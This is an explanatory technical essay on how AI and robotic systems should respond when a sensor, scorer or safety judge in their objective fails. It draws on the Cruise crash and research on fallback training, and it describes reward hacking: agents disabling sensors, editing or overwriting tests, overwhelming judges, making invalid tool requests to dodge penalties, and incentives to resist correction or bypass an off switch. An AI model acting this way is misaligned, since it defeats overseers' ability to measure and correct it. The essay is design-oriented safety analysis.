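On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her at 18.6 miles an hour and stopped with her underneath. Its fallback was then to pull over, and in doing so it dragged her about 20 feet.

A technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, explains why. The collision software used tracking data from just before the impact to work out where the car had been hit. At that point the car's laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. This triggered a move to the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mistake in its map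 kept the software from detecting this.

The choice of fallback therefore relied on the same tracking that had just lost the pedestrian. A check that used different evidence, a mismatch in how the wheels were turning, brought the car to rest 8.8 seconds after it hit her. Her body had resisted the car's motion, which made one rear wheel turn out of step with the others. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

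The car also moved too soon. It started again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and Cruise's remote staff connected only once it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that waiting briefly for their assessment would have been justified, even if the car blocked traffic. Koopman also suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have influenced the design, much as the San Francisco power cut later put pressure on Waymo. The industry calls the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", but the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so other stopping places, including the one the car is already in, may be safer.

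A system that isn't sure what has happened should prefer a fallback that is acceptable under every plausible explanation. If the impact on the Cruise car really had been at the side, staying still would have blocked a lane for a while, whereas pulling over with a person underneath was disastrous. If designers judge that dragging someone is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, the car should move only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 0.01 percent. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles, telling NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that the software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still.

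Cruise did rank its fallbacks sensibly, by how much driving ability the car had left. After a tolerable fault in a safety system, the car could finish its trip under stricter limits. After a more serious one, it pulled over, and after a total loss of its main driving system, it stopped in its lane. An AI agent could have similar levels, losing a few permissions when a minor term fails and nearly all when its main safety score fails. As the accident shows, the system also needs reliable information to choose the right level. When that information is in doubt, it should choose a stricter level.

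### Training a model to fall back

Designers choose the fallbacks described so far and decide when the system should use them. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the model learns from the reward alone when to fall back. The reward is 1 for a success, 0 for an error, and a value c in between for a fallback such as answering "I don't know". With c = 0.4, a model that could accurately estimate its chance of success would attempt a task only if that chance was above 40 percent.

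Ordinary policy-gradient methods, which make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, often fail to learn this. Suppose a model initially succeeds on 20 percent of its attempts. Falling back always earns 0.4 and an attempt earns 0.2 on average, so training favours falling back for every task, including those the model could learn to solve. The model then attempts fewer tasks and has fewer successes to learn from. Arora and colleagues prove that the learning signal shrinks towards zero as the model approaches always falling back.

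A policy with one adjustable number for each outcome shows how large this effect is. The push towards success is

probability of success × (1 − average reward).

If the model succeeds 20 percent of the time and falls back 40 percent of the time, the push is 0.2 × 0.64, or about 0.13. If it succeeds 0.5 percent of the time and falls back 99 percent of the time, the push is about 0.003.

Arora and colleagues tested this in a maze where an agent could either find its way to a goal within 50 steps or take a clear passage to a safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. The table shows what happened under RLOO, a policy-gradient method similar to GRPO:

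| Reward for the safe square | What the agent learned |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | It stopped using the safe square and made many errors on the way to the goal |
| 0.2 | It sometimes reached the goal but soon stopped improving, and mostly went to the safe square |
| 0.3 and every higher value tested | It always went to the safe square |

Only a reward close to the agent's initial success rate gave a useful result. GRPO also collapsed into always falling back at a reward of 0.4.

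Their own method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error).

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so the push towards success stays strong when successes are rare. In the example where the model falls back 99 percent of the time, the push is about 0.6, or 200 times as strong as before. But the proof assumes exact averages, and real training has to estimate them from samples. With c = 0.8 in the maze, the method still collapsed when it sampled 16 or 32 attempts per update, but not when it sampled 64.

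The researchers also trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using instructions that asked for different degrees of caution. On problems from the AIME competition, the error rate was 79.1 percent under the setting that gave no credit for falling back and 8.9 percent under the most cautious setting. The cautious setting's success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower, because most of the wrong answers became admissions that the model didn't know. The bolder setting solved at most 20.9 percent of the problems, so the cautious one must have solved at most 17.8 percent and declined at least 73 percent. This is a good trade if wrong answers do harm, but it leaves most of the problems for someone else to solve.

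Caution can also improve performance. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, a model trained with c = 0.5 won 77.4 percent of its games and hit a mine in 6.0 percent. A model trained with no reward for playing safe won 67.4 percent and hit a mine in 17.0 percent. It made errors more often late in the game, when a risky move was often its only remaining chance of a reward.

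A learned fallback can disappear during further training. Arora and colleagues tried adjusting the fallback reward so that it stayed below the model's current success rate. The 4-billion-parameter model at first used the fallback on about 30 percent of problems, but around step 850 the rate dropped abruptly to below 0.5 percent. A team that relies on a learned fallback should therefore retest it after every round of training.

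In these experiments, the model faces tasks that are too hard for it, but it doesn't lose a signal. It learns to recognise when it will probably fail, whereas a robot without its damage sensor may predict success with high confidence. Clearing a shelf recklessly is easy and earns a high task value, so a robot trained only to recognise difficult shelves would not fall back when it lost the sensor.

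The approach might carry over if the designers changed the training. They could hide the damage reading from the robot in some episodes, with the validity flag showing that it was missing, while the trainer kept measuring damage and scoring the robot with the full formula. The robot could then learn to work carefully whenever the flag showed that the reading was missing. Arora and colleagues didn't test anything like this, and it wouldn't help if the reading were lost silently, because the flag would still mark it as valid.

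## Could the system learn to cause the loss, or to avoid the response?

A system's own behaviour can affect whether a sensor or scorer keeps working, although the responses described so far treat a lost term as an accident from outside. When it does, training also adapts the system's behaviour to the designers' response. Training will favour behaviour that makes the storeroom robot's damage term disappear if losing the term raises the robot's score, or behaviour that avoids a halt if the loss leads to one that lowers the score.

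### When disabling the sensor pays

Suppose the robot can pull out the damage sensor's cable before it starts on a shelf, at a cost of 1 point.

| Way of working | Sensor working | Disabled, damage counted as 0 | Disabled, damage counted as 8 | Disabled, run halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 5 | −11 | −1 |
| Quick | 4 | 7 | −9 | −1 |
| Reckless | −6 | 9 | −7 | −1 |

With zero-filling, reckless work without the sensor scores 10 − 0 − 1 = 9, while careful work scores 6. Zero-filling therefore rewards the robot for breaking the sensor as well as for working recklessly once it is broken.

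Entering the worst possible damage removes the reward for causing the loss, because reckless work then scores 10 − 16 − 1 = −7. This works because careful work with the sensor running keeps its real score, whereas in an accidental outage every option received the same constant and the ranking didn't change. A value below the maximum can also work. If the program enters a damage of f, reckless work scores 9 − 2f, so any f above 1.5 is enough.

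If the run halts and the robot earns nothing further, disabling the sensor scores −1, so the robot has a reason to do it only when every other option scores lower. In an aisle of thin glass, for example, careful work might cause damage of 4 and score 6 − 8 = −2, and quick and reckless work would score even lower. Pulling the sensor's cable would then be the robot's best option. Designers who halt the run when a term is lost should therefore also let the system decline work for a score of 0, so that declining scores higher than disabling the sensor.

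The length of the job matters too, because the robot loses a point for pulling the cable only once. Over 20 shelves, careful work earns 120 points and reckless work with zero-filling earns 200 − 1 = 199. The deduction for disabling the sensor would have to exceed 80 points to deter the robot. A halt becomes a stronger deterrent over a long job, because the robot loses the whole 120 points.

### Why the sign of the missing reward matters

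A zero-filling learner gains by escaping measurement when the missing term is a penalty, but it has a reason to stay measured when the term is a benefit. If the designers score intact shelving instead of damage, the robot earns 22 for careful work with the sensor running and at most 10 without it, so it would give up as much as 12 points to keep the sensor on. Mohammedalamen and Bowling's zero-filling agent kept giving up reward to be monitored for the same reason.

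A learner avoids measurement when the substitute value is better for it than the reading it would have got. If the program enters a damage of 4 for every missing reading, reckless work that did more than 4 damage scores better without a reading, and careful work that did less scores worse.

Parisi and colleagues write that an agent shouldn't treat damaging sensors as a way to avoid negative feedback. Designers have to ensure this, because ordinary learning rules don't by default.

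### How behaviours that escape scoring spread

This can happen even if the robot doesn't understand sensors. Suppose each update multiplies a method's probability by e^(0.1 × score), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 100 percent. A rough method causes damage of 8 and happens to jolt the sensor loose. Under zero-filling it scores 10 instead of −6, so its odds relative to careful work grow by a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, with each update. Starting from 0.1 percent, it overtakes careful work after 18 updates. If the sensor had been bolted down, the rough method's odds would have fallen by about 70 percent per update.

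*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the same process for language models whose answers a program accepts or rejects. The set of wrong answers that the program accepts stays fixed during training, but the model can learn to produce those answers more often. Selection for accepted answers is enough to explain this, even if the model has no plan to deceive the program.

Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, trains its Composer model on interactions with real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trainer originally discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. The team fixed this by counting those requests as negative examples. They write that the model "figured out" the trick,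 but selection during training could have produced the behavior without the model reasoning about it.

It may seem odd that a behaviour can spread when the trainer never learns from it. The explanation is that training pushes down the alternatives. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and a broken request contributes nothing. In a simple policy with one adjustable number for each outcome, the push towards broken requests is

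probability of a broken request × (0 − average reward).

| Task | Success | Failure | Broken request | Average reward | Push towards broken requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 80% | 10% | −0.7 | +0.07 |
| Easy | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.7 | −0.07 |

Broken requests become more common only on hard tasks, which matches what Cursor saw. If a broken request also earns −1, the push on the hard task becomes −0.02.

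Composer also began asking users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from judging its edits and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The team caught the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward; otherwise, Composer's editing rate would have fallen sharply. The incentive is the same as for a robot that avoids the only aisle with a damage sensor, although in Composer's case no term was missing, since a penalty of zero was accurate when there was no edit.

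Many trainers subtract the average reward of the scored answers before each update, which cancels the direct push in the table. Unscored answers can still spread. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares three ways of treating answers that a model doesn't finish within its token limit:

- The trainer gave them a reward of 0, like wrong answers. The model learned to finish more often.
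- The trainer left them out of both the average and the update. As in Zhou and colleagues' masking experiment, the share of unfinished answers rose while the finished ones improved. Overall accuracy fell.
- The trainer counted them in the average but left them out of the update. The result fell between the other two.

The report calls the second outcome a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The developers chose to penalise unfinished answers, which shortened the model's reasoning without limiting its later progress. Masking only some of the unfinished answers may not help much. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), which trains coding models, found that masking 30 percent of unfinished answers made outputs grow about as fast as masking all of them. Training was more stable under a rule that masked an unfinished answer only if it met further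 conditions, such as not being repetitive.

A behaviour can also disrupt a scorer without causing any scores to go missing. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, describes using the benchmark's scoring system as a training reward. The agent learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge model and led it to pass outputs that should have failed. An extra check on the style of the outputs stopped this. Counting missing scores wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the judge was still returning verdicts.

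Such a behaviour is more likely to spread if it works reliably. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on scoring errors, describes an experiment in which a false pass linked to the word "python" cut a model's success rate from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. The model didn't exploit a false pass that worked only half the time. The storeroom gives a similar result. If the rough method jolts the sensor loose with probability q, it scores 10q − 6(1 − q) = 16q − 6 on average, which beats careful work only if q is above 75 percent. If careful work scored only 1, a q of 44 percent would be enough, so an unreliable way to avoid the response is more dangerous when careful work scores poorly.

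### Deliberate interference and reward tampering

A system that plans ahead could also work out that pulling the cable would increase its reward, without ever having tried it. Selection reinforces a behaviour only after it has happened by chance, and it takes many rewarded repetitions, so engineers may find early traces in the logs. A planning system could interfere once, without warning, when it had the opportunity.

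*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when an agent has a reason to cause the loss. It separates tampering with the program that computes the reward, such as changing the weight on damage from 2 to 0, from tampering with the information that reaches the program, such as pulling the cable or covering the lens. It defines an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if the agent can cause the event and the event raises its reward. The paper's diagrams can be used to prove that such a goal is absent, but an incentive in a diagram doesn't mean that a particular system will discover it.

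One proposed remedy for program tampering is to have the agent evaluate every plan with its current reward function. A robot considering a plan to set its damage weight to zero would still multiply the predicted damage by 2, so it would gain nothing from the change. In one version of this design, the agent considers how a changed objective would alter its later choices. This gives it a reason to preserve its present objective, even against its designers' corrections, so it might resist the repair of a lost term. In the other version, the agent ignores such changes and accepts corrections, but it would also let a fault delete its damage penalty.

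To deal with input tampering, they consider computing the reward from the agent's own estimate of the state of the world. After the robot pulls the cable, its model of the storeroom still predicts broken jars, so reckless work scores −7. Careful work scores 5, one point less than with the sensor connected. The robot gains nothing by pulling the cable, and if the sensor is lost by accident, careful work isn't penalized the way it is under the worst-case charge. But this method requires the robot's model to represent damage accurately and the reward program to interpret that model correctly. In a long outage, the estimate would also become less accurate, like any frozen estimate.

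Some current models interfere with their scoring when they have access to it. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, reports that agents edited test files at rates of 2.4 to 19.4 percent before the developers added defences. *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which models could overwrite the program that tested their code. Two of the eight models trained only by reinforcement learning did so. Six other models had first learned from examples, 1.2 percent of which contained such cheating. Two of those six began cheating within 100 training steps, and their real performance collapsed. The cheating targeted the score for the main task, so these results are only indirect evidence about side terms. They also don't show whether the models were planning or repeating what had worked.

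### Learning around a halt

A system can also learn to avoid the response to a loss while leaving the sensor alone. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Fetching boxes therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though fetching is the more important job.

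Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. A learning method is safely interruptible if interruptions don't prevent it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best with no further interruptions.

Whether a method has this property depends on how it estimates future value. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate an action's value by adding the immediate reward to the value of what comes next. To calculate the value of what comes next, Q-learning uses the best action available in the next situation, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes there, even if an interruption forced it. Suppose careful work in the glass aisle is worth 6, but a faulty sensor triggers a halt worth 0 on half the robot's visits. With Sarsa, the estimated value of entering the aisle is 3, so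 the robot goes to another aisle worth 4. With Q-learning, the estimate is 6, so the robot keeps returning to the glass aisle. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by having it learn from the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

The proofs for these two algorithms assume a finite set of situations, each reachable from every other, and enough exploration to try everything repeatedly. Constant interruptions would prevent that exploration, so the system must sometimes ignore the stop signal, though less and less often as it learns, which is awkward if the signal is meant as a safety halt. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether policy-search methods, which include the policy-gradient methods developers use to train language models, can easily gain the property.

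They also assume that the reward is correct, which matters more for a lost term. The halt itself may not affect what Q-learning learns, but if the program enters zeros before the halt begins, Q-learning will still learn that reckless work is worth 10. Deleting the affected episodes isn't a complete answer, because Orseau and Armstrong warn that this can introduce another bias.

### When a robot has a reason to accept being stopped

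*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyzes when a robot would choose to leave its off switch working. The robot can take an action directly, propose it to a person who can switch the robot off, or switch itself off. It aims to do what is best for the person, but it isn't certain what that is.

Suppose the robot has found a new way of clearing shelves that is worth 8 to the person if it is gentle and −6 if it isn't. A person who judges correctly will allow the method only if it is gentle.

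| Robot's probability that the method is gentle | Value of acting directly | Value of asking a perfect judge | Error rate above which asking is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.4 | 4.8 | 33% |
| 95% | 7.3 | 7.6 | 3.8% |
| 100% | 8 | 8 | 0% |

In the first row, acting directly is worth 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Asking is worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, because the person blocks the harmful case. The last column assumes the person is equally likely to make a mistake in either case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value has no reason to ask, and any chance of human error makes it better off bypassing the switch.

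Zero-filling puts the robot in the bottom row of the table. The program records the damage as exactly 0, with no sign that the figure is a guess, so a person who stops reckless work appears to be making a mistake. If the program instead recorded the damage as unknown, somewhere between 0 and 8, the robot would have a reason to let a person decide, though that person would still need to see the shelves.

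*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. But the original game covers a single decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. Extra uncertainty also makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many options.

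### Keeping the sensor out of reach

The most direct remedy is to prevent the system from touching whatever measures it. LEGO-RL withholds the tests until grading begins and reverses any changes the agent makes to the test files. For the robot, designers could run the cable inside a wall and mount the camera near the ceiling.

However, the scorer still has to receive input from the system, so a language model with no access to its judge's computer can still write an answer that makes the judge time out. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of scoring methods for robots, therefore requires that a search can't reach any inputs that the scorer gets wrong. This is much harder to guarantee than blocking access to the scorer's computer.

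Giving the scorer a separate sensor can even strengthen the incentive to tamper. Everitt and colleagues note that when an agent shares its observations with the reward program, it needs them to be accurate for its own decisions. A robot that covered a shared camera would have to work blind, but it could cover a camera that measures only damage without losing anything it needs for its work. A separate camera still protects the fallback from a shared fault, but designers should put it where the robot can't reach it.

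### Making the response neutral

Designers can also try to ensure that the system neither gains nor loses when the response begins. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the general aim as an agent that people can switch off safely, that neither blocks nor forces the shutdown, and that otherwise does its task effectively. When a term is lost, the program could credit each unscored action with the average score that the current policy earns in that situation. A broken sensor would then neither raise the system's average score on a hard shelf nor lower it on an easy one.

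Skywork's experiment is evidence against relying on this. It left unfinished answers out of both the average and the update, which is equivalent to giving them the average score of the finished ones. This neither rewarded nor penalized an unfinished answer directly, but unfinished answers still became more common, probably because the longer reasoning that improved the finished answers also hit the length limit more often.

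Neutrality also removes the reason to look after the sensor. A robot indifferent to the loss will leave a loose cable hanging if pushing it back in takes time worth 0.1 points. Designers could add a small reward for keeping the sensor in order, but then the response is no longer neutral, and the robot may avoid fragile aisles where the sensor often fails.

### Investigating outages that follow the system's own actions

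A heartbeat can show that a scorer has stopped, but not what stopped it. Engineers can compare how often readings go missing after each kind of behaviour. Suppose a healthy sensor misses 2 percent of its readings at random. A new way of working should then produce about 4 missing readings over 200 shelves. If it produces 12, the excess is unlikely to be chance, because a healthy sensor would miss that many less than once in a thousand such runs.

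The pattern can also appear when the system hasn't learned to make the scorer fail, because difficult tasks need longer answers, and longer answers take more time to score. For a language model, engineers can test the cause by sending the saved answer to the scorer again. If the scorer fails at random on one call in eight, three failures in a row on the same answer would happen by chance 0.2 percent of the time, so the answer is probably causing them. Scoring it with a different judge, one that the trainer never used, would show whether the answer deserved a penalty. *No Free Checker* recommends comparing the training scorer with a panel of such judges to detect reward hacking in general.

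The test result can determine what the trainer does with the answer. LEGO-RL separates faults that the agent causes from faults in its environment, and it reports a failed setup explicitly instead of recording a reward of zero. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training coding models with fixed rewards of −0.1 for a malformed tool request and 0 for a timeout or a failed task. These values are reasonable when success earns 1 and no other result is positive, but they wouldn't work for a side penalty, where 0 is the best score.

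Penalising every gap without investigating is simpler, and Cursor's experience supports it for faults that are clearly the model's own. But when the fault lies elsewhere, it penalises behaviour that wasn't at fault, as the penalty for cut-off answers did in *DAPO*. Investigating first avoids this but takes time, and it works best while the suspect behaviour is still rare. Once nearly every answer makes the judge time out, engineers have no ordinary answers left to compare and may blame the server. They should therefore save the failure rates and a set of answers from early in the run, so that they can send those answers to the judge again.

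## How should the response be chosen for a particular system?

Every response described so far suits some systems and fails in others, so designers have to choose one for each side term, and they should do so before the run starts. Once the damage sensor has failed, the robot's score no longer includes the harm it causes, and an engineer woken at night has little time to work out how bad that harm might be.

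### Questions to answer for each term

Designers can find out what is at stake by imagining that the system pursues only the remaining terms. They then need to answer four questions:

1. How severe would the harm be, and could anyone reverse it?
2. How soon could it begin, and how fast would it grow?
3. Does the system have a safe state, and who depends on the system while it stays there?
4. How good an estimate of the missing term is available?

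| Answers | Response |
|---|---|
| The remaining terms lead to the same choices | Keep running and repair the fault |
| The harm is reversible and slow, and a good estimate exists | Use the estimate, with a time limit |
| The harm is reversible and slow, but no good estimate exists | Keep running for a limited time, then halt |
| The harm is severe or fast, and a safe state exists | Halt |
| The harm is severe or fast, and no safe state exists | Switch to a prepared fallback |

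The right response can depend on which term of the objective stops being computed. A language model that loses its length penalty for an hour of training may become wordy, which a team could tolerate and correct later, but losing its safety judge for the same hour is more serious.

The smaller the gap between the options' scores, the more accurate an estimate has to be. With its sensor working, the storeroom robot scores 6 for careful work, 4 for quick work and −6 for reckless work. Quick work would score higher than careful work if the estimate understated its damage by more than 1, but reckless work would do so only if its damage were understated by more than 6. A rough estimate could therefore lead the robot to work quickly but would still keep it from working recklessly.

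### The fault-tolerant time interval

Car engineers have a formal limit on how long a system can take to respond to a fault. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls it the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives the definition as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The engineer nvdungx adds in a set of notes that the interval assumes no safety mechanism steps in, and that designers take the shortest one across all the hazardous events a fault could cause. The safety mechanism then has to satisfy

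detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval.

The left-hand side is the exposure window. Engineers have to prove that the reaction finishes before the hazardous event can occur, according to eeNews Europe's *Functional safety predictable reactions in real time part 1*.

Suppose the storeroom robot chooses how to work at the start of each shelf, and its arm reaches the first box 4 seconds later. The worst moment for the sensor to fail is just before that choice, so the interval is 4 seconds. The sensor sends a reading every second, the program raises an alarm after three misses in a row, and the arm takes 1.5 seconds to stop. Detecting the failure and stopping the arm therefore takes 4.5 seconds, which is longer than the interval.

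Raising the alarm after two misses would cut the total to 3.5 seconds. But if a healthy sensor randomly misses 2 percent of its readings, the robot would stop needlessly about 11 times in an eight-hour day, compared with about once every four days if it waits for three misses. Slowing the arm so that it reaches the first box after 5 seconds is probably better, because the alarm can still wait for three misses.

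Deciding when harm begins is the hard part. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) notes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify and divide up the fault tolerant time interval but gives very little guidance on how. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* points out that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but current practice leaves the start of the hazard to subjective judgement.

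A training run has no collision to set the deadline for a response, so its designers have to choose a threshold and count the updates until the run crosses it. In the earlier example of a rough method that jolts the sensor loose, the robot started out using the method for 0.1 percent of its work, and the odds of using it grew by a factor of about 1.5 with each update. If the designers decide that 1 percent is too much, they have 5 updates to respond, because the sixth would push the method's share above 1 percent.

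A fallback may need its own time limit. ISO (2018) explains both the fault-tolerant interval and a limit on how long a vehicle can stay in emergency operation. A hovering drone needs such a limit because its battery runs down. A system running on a frozen estimate also needs one.

### A training run and a payment agent

Suppose a team trains a language model on 256 GPUs with a task reward and a safety judge that runs on a separate server. If the judge stops responding, the model could learn unsafe habits. The team can reverse this as long as it has a clean checkpoint and hasn't released the model. The harm could become noticeable within a few updates, but pausing the run is safe because a paused model doesn't change.

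The team also has a smaller judge that agrees with the main one on 95 percent of answers. If only 5 percent of the answers are unsafe, a judge that passed everything would agree just as often, so the agreement rate doesn't show that the smaller judge is a good substitute. Unless the smaller judge also does well on a test set of unsafe answers, the team should withhold updates, store the answers and score them later.

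A deployed agent is harder to stop. Suppose one makes 60 money transfers an hour and uses a fraud score to block suspicious ones. Without the score, one transfer in 500 would be fraudulent, at an average loss of £2,000. A delayed transfer costs the company about £1 in calls and compensation. As a fallback, the agent can pay only recipients the customer has paid before. These payments make up 70 percent of transfers but only 2 percent of the fraud losses.

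| Response | Fraud per hour | Delays per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue without the score | £240 | £0 | £240 |
| Halt | £0 | £60 | £60 |
| Pay known recipients only | £4.80 | £18 | £22.80 |

The fallback is cheapest unless its fraud losses rise above £42 an hour, almost nine times the estimate. The company should take that possibility seriously, because criminals who notice or cause the outage may try to exploit the fallback.

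The fault-tolerant interval matters here too. If a transfer becomes final within seconds, an alarm that requires several missed scores will be too slow, so the agent has to check the validity flag before each transfer and hold any transfer to a new recipient whose score is missing.

### When halting pays for itself

If the harm builds steadily and money can repair it, designers can calculate how long an outage has to last before halting is worthwhile. Suppose the storeroom robot breaks £50 worth of replaceable jars an hour when it works without its damage term. Standing still delays orders at a cost of £10 an hour, and restarting takes £100 of staff time. For an outage of T hours, the costs are

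continuing: 50 × T

halting: 100 + 10 × T.

They are equal when 40 × T = 100, so halting pays for any outage longer than 2.5 hours.

Usually nobody knows in advance how long the outage will last. A simple rule is to continue for 2.5 hours and then halt. If the sensor returns before then, the robot has made the cheaper choice. If it doesn't, the total is 125 + 100 + 10 × (T − 2.5), or 200 + 10 × T, which is £100 more than halting at once would have cost. The worst case is an outage that ends just after the robot halts, when the rule has cost £225 and the best choice in hindsight would have cost £125. The rule therefore never costs more than 1.8 times the best choice, and no other fixed waiting time has a lower maximum:

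| Time before halting | Greatest cost compared with the best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3 times |
| 2.5 hours | 1.8 times |
| 5 hours | 2.3 times |
| Never halts | Almost 5 times, in a very long outage |

The 2.5 hours start when the term stops being computed, not when the alarm goes off, so a team that discovers the loss after two hours has half an hour left.

Using records of past outages can improve on this rule. Suppose 90 percent of outages last six minutes and the rest last 20 hours. Halting at once would cost £121 on average, never halting would cost about £105, and waiting 2.5 hours before halting would cost about £45. Waiting just over six minutes would cost about £35, because an outage that lasts longer than that is almost certainly a long one.

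The training team can use the same reasoning to decide whether to keep its GPUs. Chen and colleagues' full restart on 256 GPUs took 403 seconds. If another job could use the machines straight away, holding them idle for 403 seconds wastes as much GPU time as one restart. The team should therefore wait about seven minutes for the judge to return, then save the run and release the machines. At worst, this wastes twice as much GPU time as the best choice in hindsight would have.

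### Why the calculation fails for irreversible harm

Suppose the robot works near people, and without its damage term it has a 1 in 20,000 chance per hour of permanently injuring someone. If the designers count an injury as a loss of £1 million, the average loss is again £50 an hour, and the formula again gives a wait of 2.5 hours.

The 1.8 limit no longer holds, because it assumed a steady cost. If an injury valued at £1 million occurs during the wait, the loss is about 8,000 times the £125 that halting at once would have cost. The £1 million also isn't a replacement cost, as the price of a broken jar is, because the injured person can't exchange it for a working hand.

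The risk also adds up when many systems share a scorer. If 1,000 such robots lose the scorer at the same time and each keeps working during a 2.5-hour wait, they work 2,500 hours in total, and the chance of at least one injury is about 12 percent.

The estimate will probably be poor, since few teams will have watched a system work for 20,000 hours without its safety term. A team that has seen no injuries in 1,000 hours can't rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000 per hour, which would produce the same record 37 percent of the time. At that risk, the system should halt after six minutes under the formula.

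Designers should use the fault-tolerant interval for irreversible harm and the break-even time for repairable losses. A robot that halts needlessly can restart an hour later, but nobody can undo an injury. If halting could itself cause irreversible harm, the system needs a fallback other than halting.

### A staged response

Halting completely at the first missing reading would cause too many interruptions, and waiting for certainty would let too many bad updates through. Designers can avoid both by starting with a cheap response and adding stricter ones if the loss continues:

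1. Withhold learning updates at once. The program freezes any adaptive penalty weight and stores the samples.
2. Pause the run after a set time.
3. Roll back if the system made any updates without the term.
4. Resume only when the signal has passed its tests and a named person has agreed.

If a reading returns before the run pauses, the run needs no approval to continue, because it has only skipped a few updates. If every missed reading required approval, a sensor that misses 2 percent of its readings could generate thousands of requests, and people would soon approve them without looking.

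When a term is lost silently, the bad updates come before the first stage, so the third stage depends on correctly identifying when the term was lost. Even when an alarm goes off promptly, engineers should check whether any default values reached the trainer before the alarm.

The table applies the stages to the robot's damage sensor, the language model's safety judge, and a video service that ranks videos by expected viewing time plus a wellbeing score from a weekly survey.

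| Stage | Damage sensor | Safety judge | Wellbeing survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold updates | At the first missing reading; the robot also switches to careful work | When any score in a batch is missing | When the reply rate falls below 30 percent |
| Pause | After three misses in a row | After seven minutes; the team releases the GPUs | After two weeks; the service returns to an older ranking method |
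| Roll back | If false zeros reached the learning program | If default scores reached the trainer | If updates used a distorted average |
| Resume | After tests with known damage, when the storeroom manager agrees | After tests on known safe and unsafe answers, when the head of training agrees | After a check on people who didn't reply, when the head of ranking agrees |

Unlike the other two, the robot can do physical damage while its learning is frozen, so it changes how it works at the first stage. This loses little if the alarm is false.

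The survey needs a different trigger because some replies are always missing. Suppose the service sends 1,000 surveys, half to contented users who would rate their wellbeing at 8 out of 10 and half to unhappy users who would rate it at 4. If 40 percent of each group reply, the service gets the correct average of 6. If the unhappy users' reply rate drops to 10 percent while the contented users' stays at 40, the service receives 200 ratings of 8 and 50 ratings of 4. The average rises to 7.2 although nobody is happier, and the ranking system counts whatever it did that week as having improved wellbeing.

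The drop in the reply rate from 40 to 25 percent reveals the problem but not its size. The true average could be anywhere from 1.8, if the other 750 users all felt as bad as the scale allows, to 9.3, if they all felt as good as it allows. The service can narrow this range by phoning a random sample of them. In this example the sample's average is 5.6, so the combined average for the two groups is 0.25 × 7.2 + 0.75 × 5.6 = 6. The phone sample has to include people who are reluctant to answer, or it will repeat the survey's error.

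The service has more time to respond than the robot does, because people's wellbeing usually changes over weeks. But the survey uses up some of that time. If it covers the past week and takes ten days to collect, the earliest events are already 17 days old when the result arrives.

Whoever approves resuming the run should know why the signal failed and whether it has returned. At FirstEnergy, for example, the IT staff thought they had fixed the alarms, but the operators could have told them the alarms were still frozen. Naming a deputy keeps a repaired run from sitting idle when the approver is asleep or on holiday.

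### Removing a term on purpose

Designers can test a response by deliberately causing the failure, which engineers call fault injection. They run the system normally in a simulation or a small training run, then hide one term from it while still measuring that term themselves. These measurements show how much harm the system does before it responds.

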